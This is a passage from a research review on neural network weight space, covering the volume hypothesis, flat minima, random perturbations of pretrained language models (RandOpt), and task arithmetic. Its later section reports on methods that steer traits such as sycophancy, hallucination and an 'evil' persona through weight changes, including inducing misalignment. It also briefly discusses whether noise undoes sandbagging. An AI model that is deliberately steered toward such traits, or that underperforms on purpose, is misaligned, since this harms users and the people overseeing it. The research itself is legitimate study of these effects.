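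Pakman and colleagues suggest that training set size could explain why Yang and colleagues found support for the volume hypothesis and Peleg and Hein didn't. To test this, they estimated volumes for ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. Each weight could only be −1 or 1, so a network with N weights has 2^N settings. The density of states, g(A, Q), is the number of these settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

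Trying all the settings is impossible, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001. It walks at random through the settings and learns g from how often it visits each pair of accuracies:

1. Start from some setting, with g(A, Q) = 1 for every pair. Set the count of visits to each pair to zero and a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
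3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, keep the old setting.
4. Multiply g for the current pair by f and add one to its count of visits.
5. Repeat until the visits are spread almost evenly over all pairs, for example when the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average. Then reset the counts, replace f by its square root and continue.
6. Stop when f is very close to 1. Here that meant ln f ≤ 2⁻¹⁷.

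Without the acceptance rule, the walk would spend nearly all its time at the most common pairs. If one pair had a thousand times as many settings as another, it would get about a thousand times as many visits. The rule makes moves towards common pairs less likely, and the visits even out when the estimates of g have the right ratios. Reducing f makes the corrections to these estimates smaller. The walk uses the test labels throughout, so it is a way to measure the space, not a training method.

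Mele, Menichetti and colleagues had already used the algorithm on neural networks in *Density of states in neural networks* (2025), but only to count settings by training error. Counting by test accuracy as well makes the calculation much larger, so Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracy inside a window ten percentage points wide, around the peak they had found in trial runs. They split this window into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks swap settings. The longest calculation took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

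The base network had one convolutional layer, which applies small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights in total. A deeper version had an extra convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider version had 151,862 weights. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. For comparison, the researchers trained the same binary networks by gradient descent, using either the full training set or a small batch at each step.

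Each table cell gives three test accuracies in percent, in order: the most common accuracy among settings with no training errors, the average for full-batch training, and the average for small-batch training.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
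| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient descent did better than random sampling in every case. The average lead of full-batch training fell from 27 percentage points with 30 examples to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. The density curves also narrowed with more data, so a randomly drawn network that fit the data was more likely to have an accuracy close to the peak. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the implicit bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the dataset grows.

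The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 examples, where four of the 12 gaps grew, counting both kinds of training. The measure also matters, because a gap in accuracy tends to shrink as both methods improve. With the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training when there were 30 examples and 2.2 times as many when there were 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, making it the only dataset where random sampling gained on full-batch training by both measures.

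Dataset size may not explain the whole disagreement either. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein, but the networks, tasks and sampling methods also differed. Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling usually did slightly better in wider networks, and they attribute this to the particular networks and data. It is still unknown whether the lead of gradient descent would keep shrinking with thousands of examples, or in networks with continuous weights.

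### Flat minima and more data

Many researchers connect volume to generalisation through flatness. A minimum is flat if the weights can change a lot before the training loss rises, and sharp if they can't. Some argue that flat minima generalise better because they need shorter descriptions. Another argument is that if a network still classifies every training example correctly when its weights change, its decision boundary is probably far from those examples. Critics reply that rescaling the weights can change many measures of flatness without changing the function the network computes.

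Fan and colleagues found a different problem when they compared networks trained on different amounts of data. They estimated the size of each network's low-loss region, measuring the loss on only a small part of the full training set. On MNIST, networks trained on all 60,000 images had smaller regions, and so sharper minima, than networks trained on 60. Both kinds fitted the 60 images, but the networks trained on all 60,000 reached about 98% test accuracy, compared with about 68% for the others.

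This contradicts the idea that the flattest minimum generalises best, but it is compatible with the volume hypothesis. If the better minima are small, training on 60 images is unlikely to find them. Adding images changes the loss, and the large regions around the poorer networks shrink quickly because these networks misclassify many of the new images. The better networks' regions usually shrink too, but they become large in comparison, and training can then find them. For image classification, at each dataset size, the network trained on that amount of data had the largest region of those compared.

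The longest distance the weights could move within these regions was roughly proportional to D^α over a thousandfold range of D, the number of examples in the dataset. For a standard fully connected network, α was about −0.18 on MNIST and −0.34 on CIFAR-10. A thousand times as much data reduced the distance to about 28% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, these reductions in distance mean an enormous loss of volume.

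Flatness is still useful for comparing networks trained on the same data. Fan and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. Networks trained this way ended up in larger low-loss regions than ordinarily trained ones and had slightly better test accuracy. Smaller batches had a similar effect. Most sharp minima probably generalise poorly, since adding mislabelled images shrank the regions more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones.

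Volume may not be the only reason training tends to find flat minima. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research in which instabilities during gradient descent pushed training towards flatter solutions.

The pattern also had exceptions on modular addition and a toy task with points on a spiral, where networks trained on less data sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on more. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can add up to a larger volume than a few big ones. This is a reasonable defence, but it means measuring individual regions can't refute the volume hypothesis.

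The same distinction matters for grokking, where Fan and colleagues saw the region around the network shrink as the network began to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* instead estimates the total volume of settings and reports an even stronger high-entropy advantage than Yang and colleagues found. It compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, in that the network gets trapped in a solution that doesn't generalise. The two results are compatible if the generalising settings form a great many small regions.

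### Is volume an explanation?

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalisation. Whether a setting generalises depends on the new data as well as on the weights and the training set. Suppose a task has two classes, and most settings that fit the training data label 90% of the new inputs correctly. If we swap the correct labels of all the new inputs but keep the training set the same, those settings label only 10% correctly. The volume of settings that generalise is then much smaller, although nothing in the parameter space has changed.

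Once the training and test sets are fixed, the volumes are well defined, and the Wang–Landau algorithm can estimate them. The objection is to treating them as the underlying cause of generalisation. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, which depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights. If simple functions take up most of the volume and the right function is simple, most settings that fit enough data will generalise. On this view, the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias.

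Simplicity bias helps a network generalise only if the data follow rules that are simple for that network's architecture. If the correct answers were reversed for every input outside the training set, the right function would have to follow one rule on the training inputs and the opposite rule on all the others, which usually makes it more complex. A network biased towards simple functions would then do badly on those other inputs, however much of the parameter space those functions occupied.

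## What lies close to a pretrained model?

Guessing every weight at random has practically no chance of producing a working large language model, but guessing works much better when it starts from a pretrained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models and found that many of the resulting models did better on particular tasks than the originals. They call a neighbourhood full of improved models a thicket. Other researchers have reproduced the gains but disagree about what they reveal about the surrounding weights.

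### Solution density

Solution density is the probability that a random perturbation raises a model's score on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the pretrained weights, s is the score, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. Gan and Isola used σ = 0.001. This changes each weight very little, but the total distance in a model with d weights is σ√d, which is about 22 for the smallest model they tested (0.5 billion weights), 84 for a model with 7 billion, and 180 for the largest they tested (32 billion).

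Gan and Isola used models from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, that had been further trained to follow instructions. They perturbed each model 500 times. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target number. In the 0.5B model (0.5 billion weights), 0% of the perturbed versions scored at least as well as the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. In the 32B model, the shares were 64% and 60%. The share of perturbed versions that beat the original by larger margins, such as five percentage points, also rose with model size.

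A rough calculation shows how to read these numbers. For a small step, the expected score changes by g·ε plus a contribution from curvature, where g is the gradient of the score. The first term is positive half the time, however many dimensions there are, and has standard deviation b = σ‖g‖. The curvature contribution adds up over so many directions that it is nearly the same for every draw. If it lowers the score by c, then

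δ(m) ≈ 1 − Φ((m + c)/b),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With b = 2 points and c = 1 point, 31% of perturbations raise the score, but only 0.1% raise it by five points. With b = 4 points, the shares are 40% and 6.7%.

So if a model can tolerate the noise and isn't already at its best for a task, about half of all perturbations should help a little. Part of the trend with size may be due to larger models tolerating noise better, which lowers c. The increase in the number of five-point gains is stronger evidence, because a lower c alone can't produce many of them if b is small. A share well above 50% suggests that noise helps on average, although ties also count as successes.

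Gan and Isola explain how this can happen around weights that training has optimised. Pretraining lowers an average loss over a huge mixture of text. That average can be at a minimum even though, for each separate task, some change to the weights could still improve the score.

### Specialists or generalists?

If the same perturbations helped on every task, there would simply be a better all-round model nearby. To test this, Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks. Four were in maths, and the others were programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They then computed the spectral discordance,

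D = 1 − [1/(M(M − 1))] Σ C_jk,

where M is the number of tasks, C_jk is the correlation between the rankings for tasks j and k, and the sum runs over all j ≠ k. D is 0 if all tasks rank the perturbations identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. Its maximum is M/(M − 1), about 1.17 for seven tasks, when the rankings oppose each other as much as possible.

D rose with model size, and the same perturbation often ranked high on one task and low on another. Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbed models are specialists, which improve on one task but get worse at others.

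D is weak evidence for this on its own. Unrelated rankings give D = 1, but so would perturbations whose scores differed only by chance. A real trade-off between tasks would push D above 1. Distinguishing specialists from perturbations that scored well by chance requires testing the same perturbations again on new questions, as later studies did.

### A small model with the same behaviour

Thickets also appear in a much simpler network, which Gan and Isola trained to continue a curve. It sees a stretch of a one-dimensional signal and predicts the next value, then treats its prediction as part of the signal and repeats. They tested it on a straight line, using 1,000 perturbations with σ = 0.002, and found three regimes depending on the pretraining:

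- Without pretraining, noise of this size hardly changed the predictions. Larger noise did change them, but none of the resulting curves continued the line well. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
- After pretraining on a mixture of signals, including waves, lines and steps, the perturbed networks continued the line in many different ways, and some were close to correct. This is the thicket regime.
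- After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, so noise couldn't improve it. This is the plateau regime.

Varied pretraining seems to matter here because the resulting network does not strongly favour one kind of continuation over others, and a small change in the weights can make it do so. It is not yet known whether the same thing causes thickets in language models.

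### Guess, select, vote

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method, RandOpt:

1. Draw N random perturbations of the pretrained weights, with σ equal to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each perturbed model on a small set of training questions, usually 200.
3. Keep the K models with the highest scores.
4. For a new question, run all K models and return the most common answer.

The main experiments used N = 5,000 and K = 50. The method needs no gradients, and all the perturbed models can run at the same time. With N = 2,000, OLMo 3 7B reached 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors.

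The table shows test scores in percent for the 3B Qwen model. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, which use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) repeatedly perturb the weights and move them towards the perturbations that scored best. All methods had the same training budget.

| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
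|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 24.5 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| ROCStories (sentence order) | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
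| USPTO (chemistry) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |

RandOpt beat the methods that give a single answer on all four maths tasks, but not on the other three. The comparison favours RandOpt because it gets 50 attempts at each question. When ES also had 50 votes, the two were about even. To avoid running 50 models, Gan and Isola trained a single model on the ensemble's answers. For the 3B model on GSM8K, the single model answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 87.1% for the ensemble.

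RandOpt still needs a good starting point. On Countdown, it scored near zero from untrained weights at every model size. With pretrained models, it didn't improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, but began to give large gains at around 1.5 billion. The gains levelled off for the largest models and the largest numbers of guesses. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching beyond the thicket, where guessing could fail again.

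Because of a flaw in their code, weight matrices of the same shape received the same noise. When they repeated a Countdown test with fully independent noise, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.6%, so the flaw probably didn't matter much.

### Better reasoning or better formatting?

A model can produce the right number for a GSM8K question and still be marked wrong for its format. Gan and Isola therefore separated format fixes from corrected answers for the 3B model on 1,319 test questions, where RandOpt reached 86.7% accuracy. On 19.0% of all questions, the original model had the right number in the wrong format, and RandOpt fixed the format. On another 12.3%, the original model had the wrong number and RandOpt got it right. RandOpt failed on 0.7% of all questions that the original model had answered correctly.

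About three fifths of the improvement therefore came from formatting. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under this strict marking, far below the 79.8% in the main comparison, so the split can't be applied directly to the gains in the table. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

Gan and Isola define an expert as any model that does well on a task's benchmark, whatever the reason. By that definition, a thicket can consist of answer formats or writing styles as well as ways of reasoning. They also considered whether the noise just undid sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. They think this is unlikely, partly because RandOpt improved the OLMo 3 base model, whose training data and methods are public and contain no deliberate sandbagging.

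### The same gains without changing the weights

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès et al., 2026) kept the selection and voting steps but changed where the noise goes. RandOpt raised the 7B OLMo model's accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single block of layers recovered much of this gain, and later blocks worked best. Within the first block, perturbing only the query matrices or only the key matrices recovered 85–89% of the gain, and perturbing any other single component recovered at least 96%.

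Next, they left all the weights alone. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Dufour and colleagues added a random vector to the logits:

ℓ_i = ℓ + σε_i.

Each member i of the ensemble has its own vector ε_i, which stays the same for every question and every token of the answer. The member always picks the token with the highest total, so ε_i biases it towards the same tokens throughout. If a member happens to be biased towards the required answer format, for example, that bias applies to every question, and the selection step can find that member.

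The next table gives some of their results with Gan and Isola's own code, for N = 5,000 and K = 50. The last column gives the results of voting over 50 answers sampled from the original model, with no selection.

| Model and task | Original | Weight noise | Logit noise | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
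| OLMo 3 7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 60.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, USPTO | 6.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 2.5 |

Across four models and seven tasks, weight noise and logit noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases. Logit noise was better in three cases, all reasoning tasks, and worse in three, none of them reasoning tasks.

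Voting helps because the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, a vote will usually be right. For the 7B model, plain voting explains most of the gain on reasoning tasks. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for plain voting with this model on Countdown, compared with 92.0% here, and their low baseline exaggerated the advantage of weight noise. With weaker models, selection can matter more. On Countdown, the 1.5B model was too unreliable for plain voting to match either kind of noise.

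The chemistry results show that an "expert" may have little skill at its task. With either kind of noise, all three Qwen models ended at 31.9%, exactly the score for always naming the most common type of reaction. The 1.5B model's score rose fivefold from 6.3%, apparently because it gave the same answer every time.

Dufour and colleagues also explain why weight noise and logit noise might act alike. For small σ, the logits of a perturbed model are approximately

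ℓ_{θ+σε}(x) ≈ ℓ_θ(x) + σJ(x)ε,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Whatever part of the network receives the noise, the main effect is a shift in the logits. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next token. At σ = 0.006 it predicted only 25.3%. The test compared single tokens in a fixed text, so small errors could still add up over a long answer.

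The shift J(x)ε depends on the input x. The random logit vector is the same for every input and did about as well, so the dependence on x doesn't seem to have contributed much to the ensemble's gains.

The pattern was similar with images. Perturbing a vision model with 6.7 billion weights and refitting a simple classifier on top raised accuracy on the hardest groups of images by at most one percentage point. Noise in the classifier's outputs raised it by about five or six points, mostly because it corrected a mismatch between how often the classifier predicted each class and how often the class occurred.

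### Are helpful perturbations common?

Gan and Isola make two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the ensemble's gains reveal experts among the nearby weights. Dufour and colleagues undercut this by getting the same gains without changing the weights. The second is that a large share of single perturbations improve the model. A vote among 50 models can't settle this, because an ensemble can outperform the original model even when its members don't.

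None of the 500 perturbed versions of the 0.5B Qwen model matched the original on GSM8K, so its measured solution density was zero. Yet RandOpt raised the model's accuracy on the same task from 39.9% to 54.1%. RandOpt chose from ten times as many perturbations, but plain voting gave a similar score in tests by Dufour and colleagues.

They concede that their findings "do not rule out useful local structure in weight space". Their language experiments also go no higher than 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion. Adding a fixed vector to the logits is the same as changing the biases of the final layer, so a frozen model with such a vector is itself a nearby point, in a slightly larger parameter space if the network has no such biases. The result therefore suggests that helpful neighbours can differ from the original in very simple ways, rather than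 that there are none.

When they added noise to one of the matrices that process a block's inputs in the 7B model, 92–98% of the perturbed models individually beat the original on the questions used for selection. These figures may overstate how dense the thicket is, because every perturbed model was compared with the same score on the same questions. If the original happened to do badly on those questions, nearly every perturbation would look like an improvement.

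On 200 new Countdown questions, the original model scored 67.7%, randomly chosen perturbations averaged 69.4%, and those selected by RandOpt averaged 69.7%. A typical perturbation therefore gained the equivalent of three or four questions, and selection added almost nothing. The best single perturbation gained 11 points on the questions used for selection but only 2.4 on the full test. These results are consistent with small improvements being common near the pretrained model, but the differences are too small to prove it.

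### One shift for every input

Why should random changes to the weights help at all? Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, start from what deliberate fine-tuning does. For an input x, they subtract the original model's internal activations from those of the fine-tuned model, layer by layer:

F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x).

They then split F(x) into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies by input, using low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) on 18 language models and 26 tasks and behaviours. On the 17 tasks that tested knowledge and reasoning, the average accounted for 83% of the squared size of the change in activations, so fine-tuning pushed the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the question was.

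When Gröger and colleagues kept only the shared part of LoRA's update, the model retained 85% of the gain on these tasks. When they removed the shared part and kept the rest, it retained 61%. The shared part is therefore enough for most of the gain, but not necessary for it.

They also trained such a push directly, using a "shift adapter" that adds one learned vector per layer to the activations, the same for every input. It averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For a 1.5B model, it had about 40,000 trainable parameters, while LoRA had 9.2 million.

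Gröger and colleagues conclude that the original model already has the ability and that the push only puts it to use. The success of a constant push isn't enough to show this, because a constant vector can also store new information. In one of their own tests, they made up an arbitrary table of words and answers, which no model could have learned in pretraining, and a shift adapter learned it as well as LoRA did.

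Their tests during pretraining support the conclusion better. When OLMo 2 had been trained on 9 billion tokens of text, the shift adapter raised its accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. For science questions and several other kinds of task, adaptation did no better than always giving the most common answer until 105 billion tokens. The adapter only worked once pretraining had given the model something for it to act on, which may also be why RandOpt fails from scratch.

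Next, they measured how precise the push has to be for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language. The push kept at least 90% of its gain when they made it 20% weaker or 34% stronger, or turned it by up to 34°. It kept half the gain when turned by up to 50°. When they trained the same behaviour from different random seeds, every point on the straight line between two of the resulting pushes typically kept at least 99% of the gain. Each behaviour thus has a fairly wide, connected region of effective pushes, though in activation space rather than parameter space.

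Gröger and colleagues propose that a random perturbation of the weights becomes an expert when it pushes the activations into such a region. To test this, they drew 300 perturbations for each model, kept the best 20 and checked them on new questions. They found experts for GSM8K in 12 of the 18 models, though on average only 20% of the selected perturbations still helped. This is good evidence that single helpful perturbations exist in many models.

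Experts were rarer for the nine behaviours, and only eight of the 18 models had any. Among these eight, behaviours with wider regions tended to have more experts (rank correlation 0.43). Across all 18 models, the share of cases with an expert rose from 0% in the narrowest quarter of regions to 17% in the widest. A few hundred random guesses usually missed even the widest regions.

The correlation supports the proposal, but chance alone can't explain how a perturbation gets into one of these regions. Even in a space of 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10¹¹⁰ lies within 50° of a given direction. Noise in the weights may push the activations in directions that the model already uses, or most experts may lie outside the measured regions and get only a small part of the possible gain. A small gain needs only a small component in the right direction, and half of all random directions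 have a positive component in that direction.

### How many directions matter?

Researchers had known for some years that fine-tuning needs surprisingly little freedom. Suppose we pick k random directions in parameter space and let training adjust only how far the model moves along each of them. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest k for which this works nearly as well as training all the weights. As Gan and Isola recount, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2020 that a small random subspace is often enough for language models. A more recent method, TinyLoRA, trained only 13 parameters and reached 91% on GSM8K with a Qwen2.5 model, according to Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*

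A low intrinsic dimension implies that good solutions are highly degenerate, meaning that they extend in nearly all directions. In three dimensions, a random line will almost surely hit a given plane but miss a given line. More generally, a random k-dimensional slice of a d-dimensional space will almost surely miss a flat set with fewer than d − k dimensions. So if a few hundred random directions are enough to fine-tune a model with billions of weights, the set of good solutions must have at most a few hundred fewer dimensions than the whole space. This makes a random perturbation more likely to improve the model, because most of its components do no harm. But fine-tuning searches the slice deliberately, so a low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee that random guesses will improve the model much.

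Cendra and colleagues compared blind and guided search in the same slice. They picked 64 random directions, combined them with coefficients α, and scaled the result to the length of a typical RandOpt perturbation:

θ′ = θ₀ + σ√d · Aα/‖Aα‖,

where the columns of A are the 64 directions. Bayesian optimisation then chose which α and σ to try next. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and favours points that look promising or uncertain. With 200 trials, it found single models about as good as the best that RandOpt found with 1,000. Blind search within the slice did no better than blind search in the full space, so a random slice isn't an especially good place to look.

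Searching near the pretrained model produced limited gains. The best of RandOpt's 1,000 perturbations raised the 1.5B model's GSM8K score from 61.5% to 66.1% on average, but on MATH-500 the best perturbation scored 1.2 points below the original model. Searching harder often only improved the fit to the questions used to select candidates. In one GSM8K run, the best candidates' scores on those questions rose from about 80% to 88%, while their test accuracy stayed at about 68%.

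On Countdown with the 3B model, one run found a perturbation that scored 34.5%, while the next best run reached 21.3% and the original model scored 15.5%. Cendra and colleagues couldn't find the region containing that perturbation again, even when they searched the same slice. Small improvements may be common near this model, but large ones seem to be rare.

Another way to study the neighbourhood is to merge helpful perturbations into one model. If they all pointed roughly the same way, their average would be a good direction to move in. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) tested this on 25 combinations of model and task by splitting the 50 best perturbations at random into two halves and comparing them. The average directions of the two halves agreed reliably in only 10 of the 25. The main directions of variation agreed more than random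 ones would in all 25, which suggests that the useful perturbations share a low-dimensional family of directions.

Dufour and colleagues had found no such clustering among the top 50 perturbations for Countdown. But they compared perturbations in pairs, and Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs can't reveal the shared structure, because any two random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues' own comparison uses a pair of random subspaces as its baseline, rather than perturbations chosen regardless of score, so the shared structure might not come from the scores.

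In practice, merging was partly successful. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to perturbations that scored well and agreed with the others, and accepted a merged model only if it also improved on separate questions. With merging, the average score over the 25 cases rose from 41.9% for the original models to 50.0%, compared with 43.5% for the best single perturbation from RandOpt and 56.3% for the vote among 50. Perturbations that corrected the same mistakes were easy to combine, while those that corrected different mistakes worked together only in certain proportions. A vote avoids this problem because it keeps the models separate.

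The density also depends on the shape of the noise. RandOpt adds equally strong noise to every weight, although some parts of a network are far more sensitive than others. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) scales the noise for each weight matrix according to its role in the network and how strongly nearby layers amplify changes. On the 1.5B Qwen model, this method matched or beat RandOpt with fewer perturbations, using 100 on Countdown and 25 on GSM8K where RandOpt used 300.

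On GSM8K, their noise produced good models more often, but only enough to reduce the number of perturbations needed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, not 12. About 85% of the ensemble's advantage came from a better spread of correct answers: fewer questions had no correct votes, and more had between five and nine out of ten. On Countdown, ordinary RandOpt noise produced more high-scoring models even though its ensemble was worse, so an ensemble's accuracy is a poor guide to solution density.

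Yoshihara and Hamade also compared single models found by random guessing with those found by step-by-step search. The best of 3,000 random perturbations with their improved noise scored 16.2% on Countdown and 64.4% on GSM8K. Evolution strategies, which search step by step, reached 35.7% and 73.1% with a similar budget. Step-by-step search can therefore reach much better models from the same pretrained weights, but a single random step rarely finds them.

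## How do traits such as safety and misalignment vary across weight space?

Traits such as toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with harmful requests can also change when a language model's weights change. Researchers study these traits by moving the weights in random directions or in directions that come from fine-tuning. A model can often keep its safeguards after a long random step but lose them after a tiny step in certain directions.

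### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_tuned − θ₀.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) moved models to θ₀ + λτ for different values of λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, a value between 0 and 1 moves part of the way there, and a negative value moves in the opposite direction.

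*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model cut the share to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect on either measure. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the share only to 1.8%.

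Adding vectors can combine skills. With two image tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and with eight tasks the best combined model kept 91.2%. Analogies also worked to some extent. Ilharco and colleagues took a vector for classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews, added a vector for Yelp text, and subtracted one for Amazon text. The resulting model classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews slightly better than the Amazon model did.

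The network abx shows why this arithmetic only works over short distances. At (1, 1) the slope is 1. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises it by 1, but adding both raises it by 3, because the two changes interact. Subtracting too much can also undo the reduction in slope. With τ = (1, 1), the slope is (1 + λ)², which falls to 0 at λ = −1 and returns to 1 at λ = −2.

In large models, vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, which may limit such interactions. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding these vectors assumes that they are nearly perpendicular and that the fine-tuned models share a low-loss basin with the original. These conditions hold only approximately. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that, across six image and text models, simply adding the vectors kept between 77%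 and 91% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models.

### Steering traits through the weights

A task vector for a trait also contains whatever else the fine-tuning taught, such as the topics and format of the examples. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, published in 2025, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger cancel much of this by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one to show the trait and one to show its opposite. The direction they use is

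(θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋.

Contrastive weight steering has been used to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment. Activation steering, by comparison, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs. Weight steering often generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of question before the model's general abilities suffered. It also partly reversed sycophancy that a model had developed while learning another task.

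In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), Perin, Boscaini and colleagues compared several such methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their own method turns an activation steering vector into a weight change without fine-tuning. For each method, they chose the setting that gave the strongest trait while keeping answers reasonably coherent. Each cell below gives the trait score out of 100, as judged by a language model, then the percentage accuracy on GSM8K maths questions.

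| Model and trait | Original | Activation steering | Task vector | Contrastive weights | Training-free weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 / 77 | 14 / 76 | 96 / 60 | 91 / 74 | 63 / 76 |
| Llama, hallucinating | 17 / 77 | 62 / 73 | 95 / 76 | 99 / 36 | 99 / 73 |
| Llama, sycophantic | 4 / 77 | 64 / 75 | 90 / 76 | 87 / 77 | 95 / 75 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 / 79 | 9 / 78 | 74 / 74 | 66 / 77 | 62 / 79 |
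| Qwen, hallucinating | 11 / 79 | 89 / 72 | 74 / 80 | 100 / 64 | 100 / 74 |
| Qwen, sycophantic | 4 / 79 | 90 / 76 | 60 / 78 | 91 / 64 | 90 / 77 |

Contrastive weight steering produced a stronger trait than activation steering in all six cases, though only barely for sycophancy in Qwen, and did more damage to maths in five of them. The damage was worst when Perin and colleagues used it to suppress hallucination in Llama. The trait score fell from 98 to 3 and maths accuracy fell from 77% to 0.3%, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68% to 64%, so testing one ability can fail to reveal the loss of another. Perin and colleagues developed a competing method and didn't compare the methods at equal trait strength, so their results are better evidence that side effects exist than of which method is best.

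Steering a model by changing its weights also shifts its activations, by an amount that depends on the input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses this link to convert weight changes into approximate activation vectors, partly because existing activation-steering methods have trouble combining several traits.

### Safety under random noise

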